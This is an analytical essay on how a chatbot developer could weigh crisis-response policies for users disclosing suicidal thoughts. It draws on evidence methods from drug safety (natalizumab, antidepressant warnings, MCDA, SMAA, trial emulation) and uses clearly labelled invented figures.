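A one-year trial would have needed 50,000 patients for a 95% chance of observing at least one case, according to the rule of three. A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for harm that appears after a trial ends. The developer's 30-day table has the same weakness, since a user might gradually lose touch with friends and reach a crisis a year later.

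Doctors later learned to tell patients' risks apart with a blood test for antibodies to the JC virus, described in *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025). The risk of PML is about 1 in 10,000 for a patient without antibodies and about 1 in 113 for a patient with a high antibody level who has been treated for two to four years. Doctors can repeat the test every six months and scan high-risk patients' brains to catch the infection before symptoms appear.

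*Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus* reports that nearly four years of antibody testing reduced PML only modestly. That comparison divided all cases since natalizumab's launch by all patients treated, a cumulative rate that falls slowly even if new cases drop sharply. By February 2024, the overall rate was 3.43 per 1,000.

### How the models treated PML

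In the benefit-risk model of natalizumab that Nixon (2013) presented in *IMI PROTECT Case Study*, PML carried 54% of the total weight but hardly affected the result. The scale ran from no patients developing PML to all of them developing it, and only 0.15% did. Natalizumab so lost about 0.0008 points for PML but gained about 0.04 for preventing relapses. PML would have had to affect 6.36% of patients, about 42 times the observed share, for natalizumab to score the same as a placebo.

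The weights treated one case of PML as being as bad as worsening disability in ten patients. PROTECT's *What are the lessons learned?* says some of the weights were questioned and warns that patients may underestimate harms they have not experienced. When Nixon's team used a PML weight six times as large, which they had inferred from regulators' decisions, and also doubled the incidence, natalizumab still came out ahead.

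With the larger weight, however, the break-even point falls to about 1.1% of patients. Patients with high antibody levels have a risk of 1 in 113, or about 0.9%, so for them the benefits and harms are nearly equal. A developer that considers only the average user could likewise overlook a group for whom option B is a bad choice.

These models also relied on knowledge that nobody had in November 2004. IMI PROTECT concluded that regulators should have approved natalizumab initially, because its benefits outweighed its risks even at the later PML rate. That supports the decision in hindsight, but the original assessors could not have estimated the rate of an infection they did not know to look for.

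### Why suicide is harder to detect than PML

Three cases were enough to stop the sale of natalizumab because PML is extremely rare in people with healthy immune systems. Doctors can also confirm it by finding the virus's DNA in spinal fluid, along with typical symptoms and brain scans. Such a distinctive event stands out even in routine records. In *Replicating Safety Signals*, Basoglu (2026) again found the link between natalizumab and PML, using German insurance claims from 36,798 people with multiple sclerosis, although most of the diseases studied had few cases.

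People in crisis are already at risk of suicide, so an increase is much harder to notice. In the invented example, chance alone would typically move option A's count of 20 deaths up or down by four or five, which is about the difference between the options. Regulators had a similar problem with antidepressants, whose users are also at risk before they start treatment.

The developer has no equivalent of the antibody test either, since almost half of the suicides that Large and colleagues counted were among patients rated lower-risk. Even if a good test existed, there would be nobody to give it, because people don't have to go through a registered clinic to use a chatbot.

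### A score for harms not yet seen

Assessors can include harms that they suspect but have not observed when they build a benefit-risk model. For the lupus drug belimumab, the EMA project team used judgement to score a row that covered progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection, among other harms. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), the assessors gave the placebo 100, the low dose 90 and the high dose 0.

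In *Modelling the benefit-risk of medicinal products using Hiview 3* (Phillips, 2015), a guide to the software, the worst option on a judged scale of this type automatically gets 0 and the best gets 100, however small the difference between them. The zero therefore does not mean that serious harm was likely, and the scores don't estimate how often it might happen. The weight has to reflect both the harm's probability and its severity, which helps explain why the assessors reduced the weight when they thought the harm was unlikely.

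The high dose rose from last place to first when this row had no weight. Phillips describes another version of the model in which the row had some weight and the high dose led narrowly. Raising the row's share of the total weight by less than five percentage points would have put the low dose first. Phillips concluded that regulators should watch for side effects after approval.

Researchers have since collected some of the missing data. A trial completed in 2022 compared deaths and selected side effects over a year in patients taking belimumab or a placebo (EU Clinical Trials Register). A researcher interviewed by Rheum-Live (2026) about a separate patient registry saw no sign that the drug's risks increased over time.

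Suppose the developer adds a row for unobserved severe harms to the invented example and gives option A a value of 1, B 0.6 and C 0. Option A would overtake B once this row had about 7% of the total weight. A row based on judgement can therefore decide a close comparison, so the developer should estimate the harm's likelihood and severity separately. The developer should also set a date for replacing the judgement with data.

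### Making the most of sparse data

Pooling the results of several trials increases the number of people studied, but it assumes that the trials measured roughly the same effect. Chatbot trials differ in their models, users and comparators, and many exclude people at risk of suicide. Comparing deaths under options A and B would also take more than 13,000 trials the size of Therabot's.

Some methods for pooling trials cannot calculate a risk ratio when nobody in a trial died. A common fix is to add half a death and half a survivor to each group. If nobody died among 200 chatbot users and 100 people in a control group, the adjusted death rates would be 0.25% and 0.50%. The chatbot would appear to halve the risk of death only because its group was larger. Other methods avoid this adjustment, but they can't make up for the lack of data on deaths.

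Bayesian methods combine new data with a prior, which is an estimate based on earlier evidence. One simple version treats the prior as deaths already seen in an imaginary group. In this invented illustration, one assessor starts with 2 deaths in 10,000 people and another with 2 in 4,000:

| New data (invented figures) | First assessor, deaths per 100,000 | Second assessor, deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
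| None | 20 | 50 |
| No deaths in 1,000 people | 18 | 40 |
| 25 deaths in 100,000 people | 25 | 26 |

After a small trial, a Bayesian estimate of the risk of a rare harm still depends mostly on the prior the assessor chose. Basing that prior on earlier evidence assumes that the evidence applies to the new situation, which is doubtful when it comes from hospital patients or people who rang a crisis line. Stating the prior openly is still better than letting it influence the decision unnoticed.

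If there is little earlier evidence, the developer can ask experts. Each expert privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate, and the developer combines them. It can also give more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers it already knows. This method assumes that the experts know something relevant and do not all make the same mistake. Crisis clinicians know a lot about conversations between humans, but few have tracked what happens to people after they talk with a chatbot. If ten clinicians based their views on the same lawsuits, averaging their answers won't remove the errors they share.

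A developer should ask experts directly about the difference between options and keep the full range of their answers. If the experts think option B could cause between 10 fewer and 20 more deaths per 100,000 than option A, reporting only a single figure of five more would hide the possibility that B would cause fewer deaths.

### Counting near misses

A near miss is a failure that could have led to serious harm, whether or not it did. Developers can count near misses far more quickly than deaths, for example as harmful replies per million conversations. Stamatis and colleagues found three failures in 20,000 conversations with Ash, or 150 per million. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 440 per million. None of the three involved suicidal thoughts, but by the rule of three, finding no such failures in 20,000 conversations is still compatible with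 a rate of up to 150 per million.

The number of failures found also depends on how thoroughly people search. Stamatis and colleagues ran their language model four times over each conversation. In the first batch of 10,000, psychologists reviewed any conversation that the model had flagged at least once and the safety filter had missed. In the second, they reviewed only those flagged at least three times. They read 276 conversations from the first batch and 68 from the second, and all three failures came from the first. The second batch may have been safer, or the stricter rule may have excluded some failures from review.

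A developer who uses near misses as a substitute for deaths has to assume that a policy with fewer near misses also causes fewer deaths. This may be reasonable when comparing two versions of the same policy. It is riskier when comparing options A and B, because the model says less under option A and so has fewer chances to give a harmful reply, but it may leave more people without help. The developer should therefore also count harmful omissions, such as ending a conversation with someone who has just described a plan.

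Near misses are most useful for detecting sudden changes. If an update raised the near-miss rate from 150 to 300 per million conversations, the developer could detect the increase by reviewing about 157,000 conversations from each version. A large provider could collect these within a day but would have to automate most of the review.

### When one update reaches everyone

Most drug reactions depend on the individual patient, so one patient's reaction makes little difference to another's risk. But users of a chatbot share the same model, so a faulty update can cause correlated failures that put all of them at risk at once.

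In another invented example, 1.35 million people take a drug that causes one extra death per 100,000. That is 13.5 extra deaths on average, and the actual number will usually fall between 7 and 21. The same number of people use a chatbot whose next update has a 1% chance of a fault that would cause 100 extra deaths per 100,000 users in a month. The average is again 13.5, but the update will probably cause no extra deaths, and if it has the fault, about 1,350 people will die. An effects table that lists only averages would show the same figure for both products, so the developer should also report the worst outcome it considers plausible.

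Correlated failures also limit the use of the rule of three. If 12,000 people use one version without a death, this is evidence only about that version. To estimate how often updates have serious faults, the developer has to count updates instead of users. After twenty updates without a serious fault, the upper limit on the chance that the next one has such a fault would still be about 14%.

Separate safeguards help only if they fail in different cases. If a model and a filter each miss 5% of disclosures independently, 0.25% of disclosures will get past both. If they learned from similar examples and miss the same veiled messages, as many as 5% could get past both. Apps built on the same model may also fail in the same cases, even if different companies run them.

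Software has one advantage over drugs, because a company can restore an earlier version for everyone within hours. Glenn and colleagues note that the drug natalizumab can keep suppressing the immune system for up to 12 weeks after the last dose. But the company has to notice the fault first. Reliable figures on deaths could take months, so the company would have to act on near misses before it knew whether anyone had died.

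## Estimating what would have happened otherwise

A developer that traced every death among its users would still not know how many its chatbot had caused, or how many others it had prevented. Both numbers depend on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people under the comparator. Nobody can observe this directly, since each person either talks to the chatbot or doesn't.

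Harms are also easier to see than benefits. Relatives or a court may examine a conversation after a death, but a conversation that keeps someone alive is hard to tell apart from thousands of others.

In a hypothetical example, a million people tell a chatbot they have suicidal thoughts, and people like them have a suicide rate of 300 per 100,000 a year. If the chatbot had no effect, about 3,000 of them would die by suicide within a year, or about eight a day. If it caused 100 deaths and prevented 400, the total would fall to 2,700, which would be a considerable success. But all 2,700 would have confided in the chatbot, and the company couldn't tell the 100 deaths it caused from the 2,600 that would have happened anyway. Nor would any count show the 400 people it saved. The maker of a harmful chatbot could use the same uncertainty to claim that any particular death would have happened regardless.

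### What bounds can show without a control group

In the invented effects table, 25 of every 100,000 users die within 30 days under option B, which is about the same as 300 a year. Suppose assessors don't know the death rate without the chatbot but agree that it lies between 10 and 60. They can still put limits on the effect:

effect = deaths observed − deaths without the chatbot

Option B causes 15 extra deaths per 100,000 if the rate without the chatbot is 10, but prevents 35 if that rate is 60. The developer therefore can't tell whether option B causes or prevents deaths, and collecting data on more of its own users won't help, because the unknown rate is for people without the chatbot. But it may not need an exact figure. If a study showed that the rate without the chatbot was at least 30, the developer would know that option B saved lives, preventing between 5 and 35 deaths per 100,000.

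The bounds are only as reliable as the reasons for choosing the range. A company could take its upper limit from patients recently in hospital for self-harm, who die at a rate of about 130 per 100,000 in an average 30-day period. It could then claim that option B might prevent more than 100 deaths per 100,000, even though many of its users are at much lower risk. Someone outside the company should set the range before anyone counts the deaths.

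### Letting chance decide

The most reliable way to estimate what would have happened otherwise is to assign people to policies at random. The two groups should then differ only by chance at the start, so each group's outcomes can be used to estimate what would have happened to the other if the policies had been swapped.

Researchers have already done this with versions of a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with one. The researchers varied the mode (text or voice) and the kind of conversation, then measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot. These measures would suit the effects table's row on lost human contact, although the experiment was not about people in crisis.

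Random assignment can fail when people don't stick to the treatment they were assigned. In a large American trial for depressed adolescents, 10 of the 109 patients given the antidepressant fluoxetine had a suicidal event in the first 12 weeks, compared with 3 of the 112 given a placebo. A later paper on the same trial reported 16 and 12. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports that nine of the 12 placebo-group patients who had an event had started taking an antidepressant before it. Counting patients in their original group keeps the groups comparable, but it can hide a drug's harm once patients in the placebo group start taking drugs too.

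Similarly, someone turned away under option A can open another chatbot within a minute, so a trial might find little difference between A and B even if conversation matters a great deal. The smaller difference is still the relevant one for a developer choosing its own policy, because its users will also be able to switch after the trial.

If the developer can't randomise individuals, it can stagger a release. It might introduce option B in 40 regions, adding a few each month in random order, and compare regions that have it with those still waiting. This assumes that the waiting regions show what would have happened in the other regions that month without option B. The method fails if the company starts with the regions where it expects the fewest problems, or if another update arrives along with option B.

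An encouragement design randomises an invitation to use a feature instead of the feature itself. For example, a developer could hardly force users to nominate a trusted contact, but it could invite a random half of them to do so. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of invited users and 10% of the others nominate someone, and that after a disclosure 14% of invited users and 12% of the others reach human help. The invitation raised nominations by 20 percentage points and human help by 2. Dividing 2 by 20 gives an effect of 10 percentage points among people who nominated someone only because of the invitation. The calculation assumes that the invitation works only through nominations. If the invitation also reminds people that they have a friend to call, the calculation will overstate the feature's effect.

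### Outages and sudden changes

A chatbot outage can serve as a natural experiment, because it cuts off all users at once for reasons that usually have nothing to do with how they are feeling. Researchers could compare the hours or days of the outage with similar periods when the chatbot was working.

Studying outages would rarely be informative about deaths. Among the million people in the invented illustration, about eight deaths would be expected during a day-long outage, and chance alone could easily produce anything from three to 14. Some users would switch to another chatbot. An outage also shows the effect of losing a chatbot, which may be worse than never having had one. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), which analyses how users on several platforms respond to disruptions of their AI companions, may come closest to such a study, but it concerns companionship more than crisis.

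A sudden change of policy lasts longer than an outage, but companies often make such changes after a widely reported death, and the news may also affect how many people disclose suicidal thoughts. Slower trends can mislead too. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for information with 90 hobby communities of similar size, before and after ChatGPT's launch. It then repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. The two kinds of community were already diverging, at rates comparable to every published estimate of ChatGPT's effect. A developer that credits a new policy with a fall in crises should run the same check on dates when it changed nothing.

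### One drug, four comparisons

The other designs use records of people who made their own choices. Two Swedish studies of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most common type of antidepressant, show how much the result can depend on the comparison. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidal behaviour* (Lagerberg, Fazel and colleagues, 2021) followed 538,577 people who had started an SSRI. *Effect of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor treatment following diagnosis of depression* (Lagerberg, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) studied 162,267 people in Stockholm diagnosed with depression, about a third of whom started an SSRI within 28 days. The table gives the ratio for suicide attempts and deaths combined, except in the last row.

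| People who started an SSRI, compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Themselves in the month before they started | 0.62 |
| Themselves a year before they started | 4.47 |
| Similar people who did not start | 1.50 |
| The general population (suicide deaths only) | 4.3 |

The first two rows are self-controlled comparisons, in which each person serves as their own control. This removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as sex or childhood history. The method assumes that nothing else important changed at the same time, which is doubtful here because people start antidepressants when they are at their worst. Suicidal behaviour peaked in the month before treatment, so it would probably have fallen afterwards even without the drug. People also tend to disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot at a bad moment, so a developer that compared users before and after a disclosure could make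 almost any policy look helpful.

The last row uses an external control, a group from outside the study. People who had started an SSRI died by suicide at 4.3 times the national rate, but they were already ill, so this doesn't show that the drug quadrupled their risk. Comparing users who disclose suicidal thoughts with the general public would be equally misleading. Users of another company's chatbot would be a better control group, though people may choose a chatbot partly for how it responds to distress.

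The third row comes from a target trial emulation. Researchers describe the trial they would ideally run, including who could join, what the two treatments would be and when follow-up would begin. They then imitate each part with existing records. Instead of assigning treatments at random, they weight people so that the groups match on recorded characteristics. Before weighting, 43% of those who started an SSRI had recently taken sleeping pills or other sedatives, compared with 22% of those who did not. After weighting, the shares were 30% and 29%.

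This method fails when the groups differ in something nobody recorded, such as how hopeless a patient seemed to the doctor. The increase appeared only in people under 25 and was greatest at ages 6 to 17, where the risk was 2.9 times as high. Placebo-controlled trials also found a higher risk in young people, which gives the result some outside support. The self-controlled study, however, found that, at every age, risk fell after treatment began. Researchers who emulated a trial of response policies would have no real trials to check their answer against.

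### What these methods have found about chatbots

*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) applied target trial emulation to three waves of a survey of American adults. Use of generative AI was not associated with later depressive symptoms, and the effect did not differ significantly between groups of people. But the study counted use at work and school as well as personal use, so the result is little evidence of what happens after a disclosure. Perlis and colleagues also say they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people.

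Two other studies looked at AI companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and found that those who used a chatbot more for companionship spent slightly less time with people in person. But the two were measured in the same survey wave, so lonely people may have turned to the chatbot. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used social media posts to compare companion users with similar people over time. According to the summary in *Disrupted Companionship*, several kinds of adverse expression increased among the users. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without companions, which would be untrue if people start using one because they are becoming lonelier.

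None of these studies appears to have measured suicide attempts or deaths, or to have compared response policies.

### Whether it is right to randomise people in crisis

Researchers usually justify random assignment by equipoise, meaning that informed people do not know which option is better. Options A and B meet this condition, since experts disagree about them and chatbots already behave in both ways. Many people will still think it wrong to let chance decide how a chatbot answers someone who wants to die. But when companies change a policy for everyone at once, they expose more people to an untested policy than a trial would, and they learn less from it.

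In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues that evidence from psychotherapy and crisis lines casts doubt on whether stopping the conversation is the safe choice, but admits that this evidence does not prove that a chatbot's refusal does harm. Morrin proposes supervised experiments with consenting participants to compare ways of ending such conversations.

Researchers have randomised people at risk of suicide before. Around 1970, researchers in San Francisco began a trial with patients who had refused further care after a hospital stay for depression or suicidality. They randomly assigned each patient to receive occasional short letters or no contact. Fewer of those who received letters died by suicide in the first two years. More recently, placebo-controlled trials have shown that ketamine can reduce suicidal thoughts within hours, according to Wilkinson (2026), in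 *Rapid Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*. Nepal and colleagues cite a randomised trial of suicide prevention adverts on Google, which is closer to a chatbot trial because it varied what people saw online.

Safeguards make these trials more acceptable but less informative. Wilkinson notes that hospital care, monitoring and emergency treatment make it harder to detect any extra effect of the treatment being tested. If researchers phoned every user who got worse and prevented half the suicide attempts in both groups, the difference between the groups would also halve, and the trial would need about twice as many people. Researchers should still make the calls, but they should not assume that a policy that looked safe in such a trial would be safe without the calls.

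Consent is the hardest problem, because a person in acute distress can't weigh up a trial and a consent form could feel like another dismissal. The developer could ask users when they sign up, or during an ordinary conversation, whether they would join a study of how the chatbot responds to distress. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the results might not apply to everyone, but both groups in the trial would still contain only people who had agreed. An independent ethics committee should approve the trial and be able to stop it, because the developer has a commercial interest in the result.

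### Linking conversations to health records

In Sweden, a personal identification number links a person's prescriptions, hospital visits and cause of death, and researchers can use these registers without consent. Chatbot companies don't have a number that links their users to such records, and a conversation about suicide reveals far more about a person than a prescription does.

Morrin recommends asking users to donate their transcripts and linking these to later events, such as self-harm and hospital admissions. Researchers would store names separately from the other data and work in secure systems with strict access controls. Even with these protections, some of the users most afraid of forced treatment, including people who never joined the study, may stop disclosing suicidal thoughts if they hear that a chatbot shares conversations with hospitals.

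A randomised comparison of options A and B could avoid most of this because it doesn't require transcripts. The company could give a trusted third party the identities of consenting users and a code for each person's group. The third party would check their health records and return only the number of attempts and deaths in each group. A list of people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts would still be sensitive, so the company could add other consenting users to the list and use a code to mark who had disclosed.

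### The trials behind the antidepressant warning

Drug regulators have argued for two decades about what happened after they warned of suicidal behaviour in young people taking antidepressants. In May 2003 the British regulator said doctors should not give the antidepressant paroxetine to patients under 18, and the FDA issued its own advisory days later. Companies had classified suicidal events inconsistently in their trials, so the FDA had experts at Columbia University reclassify them without knowing who had taken the drug.

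The FDA then pooled 24 trials with about 4,600 children and adolescents. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.95 times as common among those taking an antidepressant as among those taking a placebo, a difference of about two patients in a hundred. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. But Spielmans and colleagues point out that staff saw the participants often and most of the trials had excluded actively suicidal patients, so deaths could still occur in ordinary practice.

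In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent label warning, for antidepressants. It later extended the warning to young adults. *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026) describes a pooled analysis of 372 trials with 99,231 adults. Among those under 25, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times as high on antidepressants as on a placebo. The drugs made no overall difference for people aged 25 to 64 and were protective from 65. All three authors have worked for the FDA and two helped write the analysis, so they are defending their own work. The trials are still the strongest evidence in the dispute.

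The same drugs also help young people. In a pooled analysis of 27 trials, summarised in NEJM Clinician, antidepressants helped 11 more in every 100 depressed young patients than a placebo did, and 1 more in every 100 showed suicidal behaviour. For anxiety disorders other than obsessive-compulsive disorder, the drugs helped 37 more in every 100, and 0.7 more in every 100 showed suicidal behaviour. The FDA intended the warning to make doctors monitor patients more closely, not to stop them prescribing.

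### Did the warning do harm?

*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) reviewed 34 studies and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. The only one that measured monitoring for suicidal thoughts found no evidence that monitoring increased. Several found that young people received less care. The Hospitalist reports that doctors' visits about depression fell by 20–40% and antidepressant use by 20–50%. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, a stand-in for suicide attempts, rose after the warnings, as did suicides.

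Stone and colleagues doubt that the warning caused the fall in prescribing. Prescriptions fell in every age group up to 54, and drug companies cut promotional spending by about 35% between 2004 and 2006 as popular antidepressants lost their patents. Spielmans and colleagues also consider poisonings a poor measure of suicide attempts.

The argument over whether the warning led to more deaths depends on what would have happened without it. Suicide among Americans aged 10 to 19 fell from 6.4 per 100,000 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2002 and later rose. Some researchers assumed that without the warning, the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line. Using this method for adolescents and young adults, they estimated almost 6,000 extra suicides between 2005 and 2010. But the adolescent rate was falling by about 0.18 per 100,000 a year, and on a straight line it would reach zero around 2025.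 Nobody expects suicide to disappear, so the assumption must fail at some point, and we can't tell from the data when.

Plöderl and Hengartner (2021), in *Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants*, instead used several statistical methods to search for changes in the trend without specifying a date in advance. They found no change that matched the timing of the warnings. The adolescent trend turned upwards in 2007–2009, years after the first warning, and the young adult trend in 1999–2001, years before the warning for that age group. They concede that the data are too noisy to rule out a small effect. Such an effect could still matter, because an increase of 0.2 per 100,000 among the roughly 43 million Americans aged 10 to 19 would be hard to see in the yearly rates but would mean about 86 more deaths a year.

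The warning's defenders also have a problem with baselines. Stone and colleagues report that the suicide rate among girls aged 10 to 14 fell by 46% from 2004 to 2007, while youth prescribing was also falling. But the rate had jumped in 2004, and their table shows that the 2007 rate was only about 5% below that of 2003. Their later evidence is more convincing. Prescribing to young people eventually rose well above its earlier level, yet suicides among girls rose too.

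The two sides also interpret the same European figures differently. European labels say that doctors should not use antidepressants to treat depression in under-18s, and suicide among 15- to 19-year-olds in the European Union fell between 2011 and 2022. Stone and colleagues take this as a sign that strict warnings don't raise suicide rates. Khan and colleagues, who had argued in the Cato Institute's magazine that the American warning led to more youth suicides, reply that Europe put its warning in an ordinary section of the label instead of a box.

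In that reply, which the Cato Institute also published, Khan and colleagues accept that the warning's effects are difficult to establish. They say the only way to find out is to remove it and see what happens. But that would be another before-and-after comparison, with the same weaknesses as the comparisons in dispute.

Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, interprets studies of individual patients as showing that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase suicide deaths among young people. Even if that is right, whether the warning caused deaths also depends on who went without treatment because of it. The evidence that antidepressants make some young people suicidal is much stronger than the evidence that the warning caused any deaths, because only the evidence about antidepressants comes from randomised trials.

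### Restrictions need a counterfactual too

The FDA had randomised evidence about the drugs but none about the warning. Similarly, a developer that switches from option B to option A after a lawsuit might have good evidence that long conversations sometimes go wrong, but this wouldn't show that ending them makes people safer. A fall in dangerous replies wouldn't show it either, because the model would be saying less and some people would have stopped confiding in it.

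Regulators can't easily test a national warning by withholding it from a random group, since news coverage reaches everyone, but they can still randomise parts of the rollout. On 15 October 2026, the British medicines regulator announced a boxed warning for the leaflets in antidepressant packs and said it did not want to discourage use (MHRA, 2026). In 2027 it will add a separate leaflet for patients at their first appointment about antidepressants. If the regulator introduced this leaflet in different regions in random order, it could find out whether the leaflet led fewer patients to start treatment.

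A chatbot developer can go further, because it controls which policy each user gets. When it restricts a policy, it can keep a random share of consenting users on the old one for a few months. It can then ask both groups whether they felt dismissed and whether they reached human help. It should not keep anyone on the old policy if that policy has a clear fault, such as readily giving out dangerous information. When experts disagree, as they do about options A and B, the comparison would give the developer evidence about the restriction that the FDA never had about its warning.

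## Testing whether the answer survives the uncertainty

Most developers will have to choose a response policy before anyone has run such a comparison. In the invented example, option B scores 0.540 and option A scores 0.511. B's lead is small, and three of the five rows used to calculate it have no real evidence. The developer therefore needs to know how wrong its figures would have to be for A to be the better choice.

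### Five kinds of uncertainty

Sensitivity analysis means changing the weights or the data to see whether the preferred option changes. Its simplest form changes one figure at a time. Probabilistic MCDA replaces single results with ranges of likely values, and stochastic multi-criteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) can do the same for the weights. The table shows which uncertainties these methods can represent.

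| Kind of uncertainty | Example for option B | Methods that can represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | By chance, a survey reaches an unusual number of users who felt better | All three |
| Bias | Users who felt dismissed ignore the survey | All three, if assessors guess the size of the bias |
| Transfer from tests to real use | The model follows the policy in tests but not after three hours of conversation | All three, if assessors guess the size of the gap |
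| Disagreement over weights | Clinicians care most about human help, and users about being heard | One-way sensitivity analysis and SMAA |
| Effects nobody has thought of | A harm that has no row in the table | None |

A confidence interval covers only sampling error, the one source of uncertainty that can be calculated from the data themselves. *Bayesian Benefit-Risk Assessment with Dependent Outcomes via Latent Factor Models* (Vamvourellis, Kalogeropoulos and Phillips, 2026) adds the choice of statistical model as another source, since two reasonable models can give different scores from the same data.

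### Changing one figure at a time

The weight on deaths is the obvious place to start. If deaths have a share w of the total weight and the other four effects keep their proportions, then:

B's lead over A = 0.1575 × (1 − w) − 0.10 × w

Here 0.1575 is B's average lead on the other four rows, and 0.10 is A's lead on deaths. When w is 0.50, B leads by 0.029. That lead disappears when w reaches 0.61, where one death counts as much as about 1,900 people reaching human help, compared with 1,200 when w is 0.50. The table gives the break-even point for every row.

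| Effect (invented figures) | B's result | Result at which A overtakes B | Share of weight | Share at which A overtakes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide deaths per 100,000 | 25 | 27.9 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Reached human help | 15% | 11.6% | 0.25 | Never |
| Meaningful relief of distress | 36% | 18.8% | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| Felt dismissed | 8% | 23.3% | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| Chatbot replaced human contact | 8% | 15.7% | 0.075 | 0.156 |

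A would overtake B if the share of users who feel relief fell by almost half, or if the death rate were only about 12% above the estimate. The natalizumab model was far less sensitive to its rare severe harm.

The EMA's project team uses coloured bars to show how fragile a result is. A red bar means that moving an effect's share of the weight by less than 5 percentage points changes the preferred option. Yellow means it takes 5 to 15 points, and green means it takes more than 15. An effect gets no bar if no weight from 0 to 100 changes the preferred option. In the invented example, human help has no bar and the other four effects have yellow bars, which mean "fairly robust" in the EMA's key.

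That label is too favourable here. The colours cover only the weights, so they don't reflect the 12% error in the death rate. They can also make the result look too sensitive to a small weight. "Felt dismissed" is almost red, at 5.1 points, although its weight would have to fall by two-thirds to change the result.

Testing one figure at a time can also miss the effect of combined changes. A would win if the weight on deaths were 0.55 and B's death rate were 27, though neither change is enough alone. The result also depends on which rows the table includes. If non-fatal attempts, which were left out, followed the same pattern as deaths, restoring them with a swing weight of 58 would put A ahead. Restoring the row for users who stop disclosing would probably help B.

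How easily the result changes can depend on whose weights are used. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* (E, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies eight methods to the weight-loss drug rimonabant, which left the European market in 2009 over psychiatric side effects, including suicide. Small adjustments to the weights from physicians and regulators changed whether the drug or the placebo came out ahead, while the drug won with weights from statisticians, who stood in for the public, and moderate adjustments made little difference. All four researchers work for Sanofi, which sold the drug. They asked people to rate each effect's importance from 0 to 10 without mentioning how much the effect could vary, so these were not swing weights.

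### Giving the results a range

Probabilistic MCDA replaces each measured result with a probability distribution, calculates the scores many times with values drawn from it, and counts how often each option wins:

P(B beats A) = P(score of B − score of A > 0, given the data)

Menzies and colleagues made 100,000 such draws for their antidepressant trial, and recommended one treatment over another only if it did better in more than 80% of them. The result depended heavily on the weights. Under the additive rule, fluoxetine beat the placebo in 2% of draws when side effects had most of the weight, and in 67% when improvement in depression had 58% of the weight.

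For the invented example, suppose that B's death rate follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around 25 with a standard deviation of 5, so that it has about a two-in-three chance of being between 20 and 30. Everything else stays fixed. B wins whenever its rate is below 27.9, which is 0.575 standard deviations above the average:

P(B beats A) = Φ(0.575) ≈ 0.72

Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. B therefore has about a 72% chance of being the better option. Under an 80% threshold, the developer could not recommend either option over the other but would still have to choose one.

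The 72% is based on a known death rate for A. If that rate were as uncertain as B's and the two errors were unrelated, the probability would fall to 66%. But some errors would affect both options. For example, if users are generally at higher risk than the developer thinks, both death rate estimates are too low and B's lead may not change. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, B's probability rises to 82%. The comparison depends on uncertainty about the difference between the options, so the developer should estimate that difference directly.

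The figure also leaves out disagreement over weights, doubts about the other four rows, and any bias not included in the distribution. It is a poor guide to rare disasters too, because it doesn't reflect how badly an option loses. If option B had a 1% chance of a fault that causes 100 extra deaths per 100,000, its probability of winning would fall only from 72% to 71%, but its average lead would fall by about a third.

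### Trying every set of weights

SMAA starts from the opposite end. Instead of asking a panel for weights and calculating a winner, assessors draw thousands of possible sets of weights and see which ones favour each option. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes three main measures:

- Rank acceptability index: bᵢʳ = P(option i takes rank r), estimated by the share of draws in which it does.
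- Central weight vector: wᵢᶜ = E(w, given that option i ranks first), the average of the weights that favour the option.
- Confidence factor: pᵢᶜ = P(option i ranks first, given wᵢᶜ), where the results still vary but the weights don't.

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) explains that assessors who know nothing about people's preferences can treat every set of weights as equally likely. With the invented results held fixed, option B then ranks first for 79% of the possible sets of weights, A for 17% and C for 3%.

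The central weights for option A include 41% on the chatbot replacing human contact and only 27% on deaths. On these figures, a typical supporter of A worries about dependence, which the developer might not have guessed from a debate about suicide.

But treating all weights as equally likely gives deaths only a fifth of the weight on average, so it is not neutral. If the developer considers only weights that give deaths at least half, B's share falls to 56% and A's rises to 44%. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) similarly found that, in a model of policies for releasing AI models, the share of cases each policy won depended strongly on the ranges assumed. SMAA is therefore much more useful for finding out who would disagree with a choice than for picking the option with the largest share.

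### Whether to wait for a study

If the answer is fragile, the developer could wait for better evidence. Value-of-information analysis estimates whether waiting is worthwhile. A study has value only if its result could change the decision, and the most any study could be worth is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). *Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations* (2015) defines it in terms of net benefit. With MCDA scores instead, it is:

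EVPI = E(highest score once the truth is known) − highest expected score now

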